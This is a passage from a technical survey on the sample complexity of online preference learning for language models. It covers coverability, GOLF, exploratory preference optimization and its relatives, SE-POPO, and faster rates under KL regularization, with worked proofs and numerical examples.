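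| L-infinity concentrability under π_ref | 6,878 | 146 |
| Chi-square coverage under π_ref | 4,730 | 3.1 |
| Coverability of the 10,000 candidates | 6,878 | 146 |
| Coverability of π_ref and one known candidate | 1.69 | 1.01 |

Coverability equals the L-infinity figure for π_ref in both columns. The candidates treat all responses symmetrically, so the best μ is uniform, as π_ref already is. The learner therefore does not lower the coefficient by collecting its own data. At β = 0.1, for example, no comparison can identify the good response until the learner has produced it, and a learner that tries 5,000 different responses finds it only half the time.

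The last row describes a learner that knows which response might be good, but not whether it is. The class contains only π_ref, which is best if that response is no better than the others, and one policy that favours the response, which is best if it is good. The favoured response contributes 0.688 to the sum and the other 9,999 contribute 0.0001 each, for a total of 1.69. The learner can choose to give this response and have raters compare it with ordinary ones. The response wins 73% of these comparisons if it is good and 50% if it is not, so about a hundred are enough to tell which is true, with roughly a 1% chance of error. A dataset of pairs from π_ref includes this response in only one pair in 5,000, so it would need about 500,000 pairs to provide the same evidence. The concentrability of π_ref is still 6,878, so the gain comes entirely from the learner's freedom to choose its data.

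A guarantee proportional to C_cov · log|Π|/ε² reflects the difference between the two problems. With ε = 0.05 and constants ignored, it requires about 25 million comparisons for 10,000 candidates and about 470 for two.

At β = 0.2 coverability is much lower, but finding the good response is no easier. There is just less reason to look for it. The optimal policy gives the good response only 1.5% of the time, and a learner that stays at π_ref forever loses only 0.003 per round in the regularized objective, compared with 0.116 at β = 0.1. Even so, the coefficient of 146 is far above the chi-square coverage of 3.1, because coverability inherits the worst-case ratio. *Benefit from coverage* results with a gentler measure exist:

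*What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023) defines coverability using an L^p norm of the density ratio instead of its maximum, and derives a better regret bound from this definition.

### Problems with several steps

Xie and colleagues state their results for an agent that takes H steps per episode. Let d_h^π(s,a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Coverability is then

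C_cov = inf_{μ_1,…,μ_H} sup_{π∈Π, h} ‖d_h^π/μ_h‖_∞,

with a separate data distribution for each step. The closed form becomes the largest, over steps, of the sum Σ_{s,a} sup_π d_h^π(s,a). In the tree that Chen and Jiang used for their lower bound, this sum is A^H.

In Chen and Jiang's other example, where many images come from a few hidden states, coverability is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. Xie and colleagues prove that this bound still holds if the images also show things the agent cannot influence, such as traffic outside a window, as long as no image can come from two different hidden states. The proof uses the fact that, for each hidden state, a single policy that ignores the traffic maximizes the chance of reaching that state together with each possible state of the traffic. Several older measures of difficulty can grow without limit in such environments.

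### The GOLF algorithm

The regret bound does not need a new algorithm. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, had introduced GOLF, short for "global optimism based on local fitting". The learner starts with a class F of candidate value functions. A candidate f consists of one function f_h for each step, and f_h(s,a) predicts the total reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. In every episode the learner

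1. picks, among the remaining candidates, the one that predicts the highest total reward from the start;
2. plays the policy that always takes the action this candidate rates highest, and records what happens;
3. discards every candidate that fits the recorded data much worse than the best alternative.

This approach is called optimism. If the high prediction is right, the policy is good. If it is wrong, following the policy leads to the situations where the error occurs, and the new data provide evidence against the candidate.

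In the third operation, the prediction f_h(s,a) for a recorded step from s to s' with reward r should match the target r + max_a' f_{h+1}(s',a'). The difference between f_h and the average target is the Bellman error. Because the next state is random, even a correct prediction misses individual targets. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, the correct prediction is 0.5 and its squared loss is always 0.25. A candidate that makes the same prediction but wrongly values both states at 0.5 has zero loss. GOLF therefore compares the loss of f_h with the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves on the same targets, and keeps f if the difference is at most a tolerance b at every step.

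The comparison removes the effect of randomness only if the class contains the function that gives the average target. The completeness assumption is that, for every candidate f_{h+1}, the class for step h contains this function, which maps (s,a) to the average of r + max_a' f_{h+1}(s',a'). Completeness implies that the class contains the true optimal value function, but it is a much stronger condition. Adding a function to a complete class can make it incomplete, because the class must then also contain that function's average target. When a whole response counts as a single action, there is no next state, so the assumption requires only that the class contain the true reward function.

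Xie and colleagues prove that under completeness, with total rewards between 0 and 1 and b of order log(TH|F|/δ), GOLF satisfies

Reg(T) ≤ c · H · √(C_cov · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a constant. The policy class here consists of the greedy policies of the candidates in F. In a problem with one step and A actions, coverability is at most A, and the bound matches a known lower bound up to logarithms. No algorithm can therefore improve the dependence on C_cov, T and log|F| in general.

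The bound limits the number of episodes, not computing time. Jin and colleagues note that GOLF's optimistic choice can't be computed efficiently in general, since it requires searching the whole set of remaining candidates. Coverage by the base model matters again for computing time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves this for a family of alignment problems with a KL term. In these problems, an algorithm must either query the reward at least Y/8 times, where Y is the number of possible responses, or draw a number of samples that grows with the base model's coverage coefficient, up to limits that are exponential in 1/β and in the number of parameters.

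### Why existence is enough

The proof is easiest to follow for one prompt and directly observed rewards. Let f_t be the candidate the learner picks in round t, π_t its policy, and e_t(y) = f_t(y) − r(y) its error, which lies between −1 and 1. Two facts hold with high probability.

Because f_t is chosen optimistically and the true reward function is still among the candidates, the value predicted under f_t is at least the best policy's true value. The regret of round t is therefore at most E_{π_t}[e_t].

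Fit: f_t has survived the test on all earlier data, so Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[e_t²] is at most of order b.

The first fact concerns errors on the new policy's responses, and the second concerns errors on those of the earlier policies. Let D_t(y) = Σ_{i<t} π_i(y), the expected number of times the learner has given response y before round t. Changing measure from the earlier policies to the new one involves the ratio π_t(y)/D_t(y), which is infinite for a response that only the new policy can give. Xie and colleagues deal with this by splitting the history of each response into two phases.

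Write s(y) = sup_π π(y), so that the sum of s(y) over all responses is C_cov. A response is in its burn-in phase as long as D_t(y) < s(y). During this phase D_t(y) stays below s(y), and the round that ends it adds at most s(y) more. The learner therefore gives y at most 2·s(y) times in expectation while y is in burn-in. Errors are at most 1, so the burn-in phases of all responses together cost at most

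Σ_y 2·s(y) = 2·C_cov,

however long the learning lasts. Some responses may never leave this phase, but then the learner gives them so rarely that they hardly matter.

For the remaining rounds, in which D_t(y) ≥ s(y), multiply and divide by √D_t(y) and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

Σ_t Σ_y π_t(y)·e_t(y) ≤ √(Σ_t Σ_y π_t(y)²/D_t(y)) · √(Σ_t Σ_y D_t(y)·e_t(y)²).

The second root is at most of order √(b·T), because the inner sum for each round is exactly the quantity that the fit limits. In the first root, D_t(y) ≥ s(y) implies D_t(y) ≥ ½·(D_t(y) + s(y)), and one of the two factors π_t(y) is at most s(y). Hence

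Σ_t π_t(y)²/D_t(y) ≤ 2·s(y) · Σ_t π_t(y)/(D_t(y) + s(y)).

The last sum grows only logarithmically. If every policy gives y with probability s(y), then D_t(y) = (t−1)·s(y), and the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about log T. In general each term u is at most 1 and so satisfies u ≤ 2·log(1+u). The logarithms telescope, which gives

Σ_t π_t(y)/(D_t(y) + s(y)) ≤ 2·log((D_{T+1}(y) + s(y))/s(y)) ≤ 2·log(T+1).

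Summing over responses brings in Σ_y s(y) = C_cov once more, so the first root is at most √(4·C_cov·log(T+1)). Altogether, up to constants,

Reg(T) ≤ C_cov + √(C_cov · b · T · log T).

If each policy corresponds to one candidate reward function, b is of order log|Π| plus logarithms of T and 1/δ, and the main term is of order √(C_cov · T · log|Π| · log T). With H steps, the same argument applies to the Bellman errors at each step, and summing over the steps gives the factor H.

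The distribution μ* appears only in the proof, through s(y) = C_cov·μ*(y), and GOLF never computes it. The sum of the s(y) limits the learner's total unexpected error, because each response can contribute only in proportion to the highest probability that any policy gives it.

The argument depends on squared errors. A candidate that is 0.5 too high on half of a policy's responses and 0.5 too low on the other half has an average error of zero, so a test based on averages would not discard it. Xie and colleagues give an example with two actions, a coverability of at most 6 and d irrelevant background factors. OLIVE, an older algorithm that tests average errors, needs a number of episodes proportional to d in this example, whereas GOLF's regret grows only with √(log d). Jin and colleagues had bounded GOLF's regret with a dimension that also uses average errors, and this dimension is of order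 d in the example too. Xie and colleagues therefore proposed a more general measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which covers problems where either coverability or this dimension is small.

The potential argument also works when feedback arrives only at the end of an episode, as it does when a rater judges a finished answer. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the average shortfall in that setting, apart from approximation errors, by a multiple of

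H · [log(N/δ)/λ + λ·C_cov·log T/T],

where N measures the size of the function class and λ is a parameter of the algorithm. The best λ makes this 2H·√(C_cov·log(N/δ)·log T/T), which is the same dependence on coverability and T as for GOLF.

### Weaker conditions that fail online

Offline learners can succeed under conditions weaker than all-policy concentrability. Xie and colleagues examined whether either of two conditions weaker than coverability would likewise suffice for online learners.

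Pessimistic offline methods need only a dataset that covers the optimal policy. The online counterpart, that some distribution covers the optimal policy, always holds because the optimal policy's own distribution covers it with coefficient 1. The condition therefore holds even in Chen and Jiang's tree, where learning takes exponentially many episodes, so it cannot guarantee efficient learning.

The other condition, generalized concentrability, uses the function class instead of density ratios. It requires only that errors on the data limit errors elsewhere: for every candidate f and every policy π, the squared Bellman error of f under π, summed over the steps, is at most C times its value under μ. Under completeness, this condition guarantees an offline shortfall of order H·√(C·log|F|/n) after n samples. The existence of a suitable μ is not enough for online learning.

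The 10,000 responses show why. Suppose the learner observes rewards directly and has 10,000 candidate reward functions, each giving reward 1 to a different response and 0 to the rest. If μ always gives the good response, every wrong candidate predicts 0 there when the reward is 1, so its squared error under μ is 1, the largest possible on any response. The generalized coefficient is therefore 1. An offline learner with this dataset identifies the good response immediately because the dataset contains no other, while an online learner still has to find it among the 10,000.

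Xie and colleagues turn this into a theorem for problems with only two actions per step by placing the reward at one leaf of a binary tree. Their class is complete and the generalized coefficient is at most C, but any algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(X, 2^Ω(H), 2^Ω(C))

episodes to come within 0.1 of the optimum with probability 0.9, where X is the number of states and Ω hides constants. The construction exploits the fact that the condition adds up errors over all steps. Whether a version that requires coverage at every single step would be enough remained open.

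Both conditions fail because they allow μ to encode which policy is optimal. Coverability prevents this by requiring μ to cover every policy in the class, including those the learner cannot yet rule out.

### What the function class contributes

Besides coverability, the GOLF guarantee requires completeness, and its bound contains log|F|. Later work replaced completeness with other assumptions. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner has one class containing the true optimal value function and another containing the density ratios between any two of its policies. The algorithm truncates large ratios and needs a number of episodes polynomial in C_cov and the logarithms of the two class sizes. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) lets the learner return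 to any state it has already visited. The learner can then repeat the same action many times and average the targets, so it needs only a class that contains the true optimal value function. Text generation avoids the difficulty because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so there is no random transition to average over.

*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) shows that low coverability does not make online learning efficient when the learner has only a class of policies, and leaves open whether a simulator would help. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it does not. They construct a class of 2^H policies and a family of environments with a coverability of 2. Even if the learner can query the outcome of any action in any state, any deterministic algorithm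 that returns a policy from the class needs a number of queries exponential in H to come within 1/8 of the optimum.

Their environments resemble a combination lock. Each step has a good and a bad hidden state, and only the correct action keeps the agent in the good one. The agent receives a reward at the end if every action was correct. Coverability is low because each step has only two hidden states and Krishnamurthy and colleagues calculate it over states alone. But the agent sees only observations, which come from an enormous set and almost never repeat, so it cannot tell which hidden state it is in or at which step it went wrong. The result is consistent with the guarantees for value functions because a class of value functions large enough for all these environments has a size doubly exponential in H, which makes log|F| exponential in H.

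In preference learning with a KL term, this difference between policies and value functions largely disappears. Each policy also represents a hypothesis about the reward, so log|Π| can replace log|F| in the bound if Π contains π*.

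## Exploratory preference optimization, 2024 and 2025

GOLF achieves optimism by searching all remaining candidates, which is impossible for a language model. In May 2024 Xie and colleagues, a group that included two of the researchers who had introduced coverability, showed that adding one term to the DPO loss has a similar effect. They called the method exploratory preference optimization (XPO) and bounded the number of comparisons it needs in terms of coverability.

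### How online DPO gets stuck

Online DPO draws both responses from its current policy, so raters see a new kind of answer only if that policy produces one. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can take a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, even in a problem with no prompt and only two responses.

Response a has reward 1 and response b has reward 1/2. The reference policy gives a with the tiny probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), and the policy class contains only π_ref and the optimal policy π*. In the first round both samples are b with probability (1 − ε)² ≥ 1 − 2ε. The rater then compares b with itself, and for every policy π the DPO loss on this pair is

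−log σ(β log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] − β log[π(b)/π_ref(b)]) = −log σ(0) = log 2.

The pair carries no information, and the gradient of the loss is zero. A learner that starts at π_ref therefore stays there for the second round. The probability of sampling only b for T rounds is at least (1 − 2ε)^T, which is still about 37% at T = 1/(2ε) = ½·exp(1/(8β)).

At β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds, and at β = 0.005 about 36 billion. Each of these rounds has a large shortfall. At β = 0.01 it is 0.375, because the optimal policy almost always gives *a*, for a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.125, while π_ref earns 0.5. Xie and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at least 1/8 for every β below about 0.087.

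Yet the problem is easy. Its coverability is at most 2, because the class has only two policies. A learner that deliberately tried a could tell the two rewards apart after a few hundred comparisons, since a beats b in 62% of them. π* and π_ref have the same DPO loss on the uninformative pairs, so the failure depends on how the learner breaks the tie.

### One more term in the loss

XPO breaks such ties in favour of the policy that moves away from the reference responses. In round t the learner

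1. draws one response y_t from its current policy π_t and another, ỹ_t, from π_ref;
2. asks a rater which is better and adds the labelled pair to the dataset;
3. chooses as π_{t+1} the policy in Π that minimizes

α Σ_{i≤t} log π(ỹ_i|x_i) − Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The first sum is the exploration bonus, weighted by α > 0. Minimizing this sum lowers the likelihood of the responses that came from π_ref. The second sum is the usual DPO loss over all labelled pairs. With α = 0, the method is online DPO except for the source of the second response.

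In the example with two responses, XPO's first round also usually produces two copies of b. The DPO loss is then the same for both policies, but at β = 0.01 the bonus term is almost zero for π_ref and about −37.5α for π*. XPO therefore switches to π* after one round and starts comparing a with b.

If a were no better than b, it would win only half of the comparisons, and the DPO loss of π* would exceed that of π_ref by about 0.031 per comparison. With α well below 0.0008, this difference in loss outweighs the bonus, and XPO returns to π_ref in most rounds. The bonus therefore makes the learner test an untried response without forcing it to keep choosing that response.

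### Why lowering a likelihood is optimism

Optimism, as in GOLF, means preferring hypotheses that predict a high value. XPO has no explicit reward function, but each policy π is optimal for an implied reward

r_π(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + V_π(x),

where V_π(x) is the regularized value that π would achieve if r_π were the true reward. Comparisons determine only differences in reward and so leave V_π(x) open. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, fix it by requiring the average reward to be zero under some chosen calibration policy. With π_ref as the calibration policy, averaging both sides over its responses gives 0 = −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π) + V_π, and therefore

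V_π(x) = β · KL(π_ref(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)).

This divergence is larger when π gives the reference responses a lower average log-likelihood. Adding α·log π(ỹ) to the loss is therefore the same, on average and up to a constant, as subtracting (α/β)·V_π. In the example, β·KL(π_ref ‖ π*) is 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.375, which equals the amount by which the optimal policy outperforms π_ref.

The bonus rewards a different divergence from the reference policy than the one the objective J_β penalizes, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. The penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over the responses of π and is large when π gives responses that π_ref rarely gives. The bonus involves KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over reference responses and is large when π gives them very low probability.

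Zhang and colleagues also examine how the bonus affects a gradient step. Rewriting the average over π_ref as an average over π gives

E_ref[∇ log π(y|x)] = E_π[exp(−r̂(x,y)/β) · ∇ log π(y|x)], where r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The weight exp(−r̂/β) is largest for responses with a low implied reward. A step that lowers their likelihoods moves probability towards responses with a higher implied reward under the current hypothesis.

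### Splitting the regret

The analysis of XPO starts from the fact that r(x,y) − β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] has the same value for every response to a prompt, namely the optimal regularized value. To calculate J_β(π*), one can therefore average this expression over responses from any policy, including π_ref. Subtracting J_β(π_t) and rearranging gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π_t) = β·E_ref[log π_t(ỹ|x) − log π*(ỹ|x)] + E[δ_t(y,ỹ)],

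where y comes from π_t, ỹ comes from π_ref, and

δ_t(y,ỹ) = β log[π_t(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π_t(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)] − [r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ)].

The term with the logarithms measures how optimistic π_t is. It is negative if π_t gives the reference responses a lower average log-likelihood than π* does. The quantity δ_t is the error in π_t's implied reward difference between a new response and a reference response.

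Fitting the comparisons keeps δ_t small on responses from earlier policies, but regret depends on δ_t for responses from π_t, so a regret bound needs some measure that relates the two.

### The sequential extrapolation coefficient

Xie and colleagues use a preference version of the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC), the measure from the 2022 paper on coverability:

SEC = sup Σ_t (E_{π_t}[δ_t])² / max(V_max², Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[δ_t²]).

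The supremum is over all sequences π_1, …, π_T of policies in Π. In every average, the second response comes from π_ref. V_max bounds the implied rewards |β log(π/π_ref)|. Each numerator is the squared average error of π_t on the data it is about to collect. The denominator sums π_t's squared errors on the data from all earlier rounds, with a minimum of V_max² to keep the first few rounds from dominating.

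Suppose a learner plays the same wrong policy in every round, with a constant error of V_max. The terms are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows only like log T. But if each new policy is wrong only on responses that no earlier policy has given, every term is 1 and the sum is T. The coefficient measures how often a learner can encounter errors that were not visible in its past data.

Low coverability rules out a long series of such surprises. The proof adapts the argument that Xie and colleagues used for GOLF in 2022, in which each response has a burn-in phase. Errors are at most 4V_max, so after division by V_max² a round contributes at most 16 times the probability that π_t gives a response still in burn-in. These probabilities sum to at most 2C_cov over all rounds, for a total of 32C_cov. For the other responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cancels the past squared errors and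 leaves

Σ_t Σ_y π_t(y)² / Σ_{i<t} π_i(y),

which is of order C_cov · log T by the same logarithmic sum as before. Hence SEC ≤ O(C_cov · log T).

Each comparison involves two responses, so the ratio should contain the probabilities of both. If the second response always comes from the same policy, its probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The result therefore holds for any fixed sampling policy, not just π_ref.

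The cancellation fails if both responses come from the current policy. Xie and colleagues report that sampling both responses this way can prevent adequate exploration at small β even when π_ref has good coverage, although their experiments do so. With several prompts, the relevant coverability is the average over prompts, because the ideal distribution is a joint distribution over prompts and responses.

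The SEC can also be small when coverability is large. Suppose the policies in Π have the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨φ(x,y), θ⟩/β),

where φ(x,y) lists d known features of a response and θ contains their weights. If the true reward is linear in the same features with weights θ*, the error becomes

δ_t(y,ỹ) = ⟨φ(x,y) − φ(x,ỹ), θ_t − θ*⟩.

If X_t is the average feature difference in round t, the numerator is ⟨X_t, θ_t − θ*⟩², and the sum in the denominator is at least Σ_{i<t} ⟨X_i, θ_t − θ*⟩². A term can be large only if X_t points in a direction that earlier rounds have hardly explored. There are only d independent directions, so the SEC is of order d up to logarithmic factors.

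For example, if the features of 10,000 responses are spaced evenly around a circle, then d = 2 and each response is the best one for some choice of weights. As β approaches zero, the policies become deterministic and coverability approaches 10,000, while the SEC stays of order 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. Comparisons of a few responses reveal the weights, which determine all the other rewards. Coverability cannot reflect this because it depends only on the probabilities of responses, not on how their rewards are related.

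### The theorem and the source of its factors

The main theorem makes two assumptions besides the Bradley–Terry model. Realizability requires Π to contain the optimal policy π*. Bounded density ratios require |log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| ≤ V_max/β for every policy in Π and every response. For policies with implied rewards in the same range as the true ones, V_max is about R_max. With a suitable α, the best of XPO's policies then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

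J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ c · (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T),

where c is a constant. A more general version has the SEC in place of C_cov · log T.

To see where the factors come from, let I_t be the term for round t in the SEC. For any η > 0, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

E[δ_t] ≤ I_t/(2η) + (η/2) · (V_max² + Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[δ_t²]).

Summed over rounds, the terms I_t/(2η) contribute at most SEC/(2η). Apart from a small term with V_max², what remains of the regret in round t is

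β·E_ref[log π_t − log π*] + (η/2) · Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[δ_t²].

This sum is the level of optimism plus the error on past data, and XPO chooses π_t by minimizing an estimate of it. The optimal policy π* would make both parts zero. Since π* is in the policy class, the sum for π_t can exceed zero only by the estimation error. Balancing the SEC term against this error produces the square root.

The factor log(|Π|T/δ) appears because the estimate must be accurate for all policies and rounds at once. One factor of log T comes from the bound on the SEC, and the other from summing estimation errors that shrink like 1/t.

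The remaining factor, (V_max + R_max)·exp(2R_max), arises because maximum likelihood bounds errors in win rates, while δ_t is an error in rewards. Let u be the reward difference that a policy implies for some pair, and let v be the true difference, which is at most R_max in absolute value.

- If u lies between −2R_max and 2R_max, the slope of σ between u and v is at least exp(−2R_max)/4, so the reward error is at most 4·exp(2R_max) times the error in the win rate.
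- If u lies outside that range, the win rates differ by at least exp(−2R_max)/8, while the reward error is at most V_max + R_max.

The exponent depends only on the true reward range because an implied reward difference far beyond that range produces a detectable error in the win rate. Splitting the cases at R_max + 1 instead of 2R_max would reduce the exponential to exp(R_max), but this argument cannot remove it entirely.

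The bound has no factor of exp(1/β). The assumption on density ratios allows C_cov to be as large as exp(V_max/β), but in the example with two responses, C_cov is at most 2 for every β. XPO therefore avoids the exponential number of rounds that online DPO needs in that example.

For a tolerated shortfall of ε, the required number of comparisons is, up to logarithms,

(V_max + R_max)² · exp(4R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε².

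Squaring the bound doubles the exponent. With V_max = R_max, the factor that depends on the reward range is about 220 at R_max = 1 and about 5 × 10^10 at R_max = 5.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round. Unlike GOLF's objective, this loss is differentiable, so developers can use ordinary gradient methods. But the exploration bonus makes the loss non-convex even for policies that are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues expect minimization to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also where online DPO fails and exploration matters most.

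### Two methods from the same month

Cen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues published their methods within days of XPO. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) starts from a reward model. It minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons minus α times the value that the best policy would achieve under the model. The calibration condition turns this value into

−β · E_cal[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

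where the average is over responses from the calibration policy. VPO can thus train the policy directly, like DPO. If the calibration policy is π_ref, the result is XPO's loss with a different scale for α.

VPO also applies to fixed datasets, where its extra term has the opposite sign. The term then raises the likelihood of the calibration policy's responses and makes the learner choose a reward model with a low optimal value from among those that fit the data. This form of pessimism needs no explicit error bars, which are very hard to compute for a large neural network.

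Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for linear rewards in both settings, at the rates known from standard reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues noted in May 2024 that VPO's sample complexity bound depended exponentially on the KL coefficient, whereas their bound for XPO does not, and their theorem also covers general policy classes. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues deliberately avoid in their analysis of XPO.

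In self-exploring language models (SELM), the learner similarly looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons and gives some policy a large advantage over π_ref. Solving for that policy again gives the DPO loss plus a multiple of the log-likelihood of reference responses. In practice, SELM replaces π_ref with the newly trained policy after each iteration, so the reference policy in both the KL penalty and the bonus keeps changing.

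The first version of the SELM paper had no bound on the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues added one in the second version, using the proof technique from XPO.

### Removing the exponential in the reward range

The guarantees for all three methods still grew exponentially with R_max. Xie and colleagues considered this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and noted that every earlier guarantee for the model shared it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues showed that the exponential dependence is avoidable. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, changes both the exploration bonus and the policy that supplies the second response.

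The core of SE-POPO is a subroutine called POPO, which measures performance in win rates. Let π_sam be the policy that supplies the second response. Instead of the predicted reward of π, POPO's bonus contains its predicted win rate against π_sam:

α · E[σ(β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)])], with y from π and y' from π_sam.

Comparisons estimate win rates directly, so there is no need to divide by the slope of σ. Over T rounds, the total amount by which the learner's win rate against π_sam falls short of that of the highest-reward policy is, up to constants, at most

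√(d · T · log(T/d) · log(|R|/δ)) + β · T · C_KL.

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and d measures the complexity of the preference model. C_KL is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from π_ref, averaged over prompts. This term therefore depends only logarithmically on the coverage of π_ref. For example, if π_ref gives the best response with probability 1/10,000, C_KL is about 9.2. A small β makes the term negligible.

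A high win rate against a weak opponent does not guarantee a high reward. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a conversion that applies when the learner's response y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y'. If y* is the best response, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y')].

Under this condition, y beats y' at most 73.1% of the time. If y* beats y' more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by more than 1/20, while the rewards differ by at most R_max. Otherwise, either the win rates differ by at least 1/20, or all the reward differences lie in the steep part of the curve, where a gap in reward produces a comparable gap in win rate.

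SE-POPO obtains such a strong sampler even when π_ref is poor by running POPO about R_max times and using each run's output as the next run's sampler. Suppose the best response has reward 10, the initial sampler's response has reward 0, and each run finds a response whose win rate against the current sampler is within 5 percentage points of the best response's. The best response almost always beats the initial sampler, so the first run's response must win at least about 95% of the time, which requires a reward of at least about 2.9. With that response as the sampler, the second run reaches at least 5.9, and the next two reach at least 8.5 and 9.7.

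Every run requires the same modest accuracy. If the learner compared responses only with those from the original sampler, it would have to distinguish a response that loses 0.0061% of its comparisons from one that loses 0.0045%.

The complexity argument requires the second response to come from a fixed sampler, so that the sampler's probability cancels, while informative comparisons require a sampler that improves with the learner. SE-POPO meets both requirements by keeping the sampler fixed within a run and replacing it between runs. Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential factor is a real limitation of methods that always draw the second response from π_ref, not just a weakness of the proofs. They support this with the flatness of σ and an experiment, but do not prove a lower bound.

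SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the highest plain reward using, up to logarithms,

d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε²

comparisons, provided that C_KL is bounded and β is small compared with 1/√T. The seventh power comes from several steps. Converting win rates to rewards costs a factor of R_max, and errors from about R_max runs add up, which gives R_max² for the probability that the final sampler is still too weak. Each such failure can cost as much as R_max in reward, so the final shortfall is proportional to R_max³/√T. Solving for T squares this to R_max⁶, and the number of runs supplies the last factor. At R_max = 5 the result is about 78,000, compared with 5 × 10^10 for XPO, though both figures ignore constants.

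The bound of Chen and colleagues does not contain coverability. In the main theorem, d is the number of features in a model that makes the win probability itself linear:

P(y beats y' | x) = ⟨φ(x,y,y'), θ⟩.

This is a restrictive assumption, because Bradley–Terry win rates are generally not linear in the features that determine the reward. An appendix replaces d with a preference-based generalized eluder coefficient. The name goes back to the eluder dimension, which counts how many times a class of functions can be surprised by a new input after fitting earlier ones. The coefficient is the smallest d_P for which every sequence of policies and reward functions satisfies

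Σ_t E_{π_t}[P_t − P] ≤ √(d_P · Σ_t Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[(P_t − P)²]) + √(d_P · T),

where P_t is the predicted win rate against the sampler and P the true one.

This coefficient plays the same role as the SEC but measures errors in win rates instead of rewards. The burn-in argument still applies because the sampler is fixed within each run and the errors are at most 1. Therefore d_P is at most of order C_cov · log T, and a bound based on coverability can avoid the exponential in R_max but still includes the factor C_cov. Since SE-POPO also needs a small β, its policy class can contain nearly deterministic policies. In the earlier problem with 10,000 possible good responses, their coverability approaches 10,000.

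## Faster rates from KL regularization, late 2024 to 2026

XPO's guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, the usual rate for plain reward, even though its measure of shortfall includes the KL term. In November 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved that the KL term permits a rate of 1/ε, and within a year others had proved regret bounds that grow only logarithmically with T. The proofs share one inequality but differ in how they handle coverage.

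### The cost of a small error

Without a KL term, a small error in the learned reward can change which response the learner chooses. If two responses differ in reward by 0.01 and the learner ranks them in the wrong order, it loses 0.01 in every round. With a KL term, the learner mixes the two responses instead. Suppose π_ref gives each response half the time, β = 0.1, and the learner estimates the reward gap as −0.01 when it is 0.01. The optimal policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time, and the learner gives it 47.5%. The regularized shortfall is 0.0005, a twentieth of the loss without the KL term.

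To derive the general rule, fix a prompt and let Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error of the learned reward. The policy π̂ that is optimal for r̂ is proportional to π*(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β). Now introduce the error gradually, through the policies

π_s(y) ∝ π*(y) · exp(sΔ(y)/β), for s from 0 to 1,

which lead from π* at s = 0 to π̂ at s = 1. The shortfall of π_s is

β · KL(π_s ‖ π*) = s · E_{π_s}[Δ] − β log E_{π*}[exp(sΔ/β)].

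The derivative of the logarithmic term with respect to s is E_{π_s}[Δ], which cancels against part of the derivative of the first term. What remains is s times the derivative of E_{π_s}[Δ], and that derivative equals Var_{π_s}(Δ)/β. Integrating gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_{π_s}(Δ) ds ≤ (1/(2β)) · max_s Var_{π_s}(Δ).

The offline results rest on a similar inequality, which Zhao and colleagues derived with the mean value theorem. Its right-hand side is (1/β)·E_{π'}[Δ²], where π' is one of the policies π_s. The variance form also explains why comparisons are sufficient feedback. A variance does not change if all the errors shift by the same amount. It equals half the mean squared difference between the errors of two independent responses, and comparisons provide information about these differences.

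Earlier analyses had bounded the shortfall by the average size of Δ instead of its square. They compared true and estimated values under π* and π̂, then dropped the amount by which π̂ beats π* in the learned objective, since this term can only reduce the shortfall. But the dropped term cancels the part of the error that is linear in Δ.

With n samples, errors are typically of order 1/√n. From these errors, the older argument gives a bound of order 1/√n on the shortfall, and the new one gives a bound of order 1/(βn). The new bound is smaller only once the errors fall below about β, which takes on the order of 1/β² samples, or 100 at β = 0.1 and 10,000 at β = 0.01.

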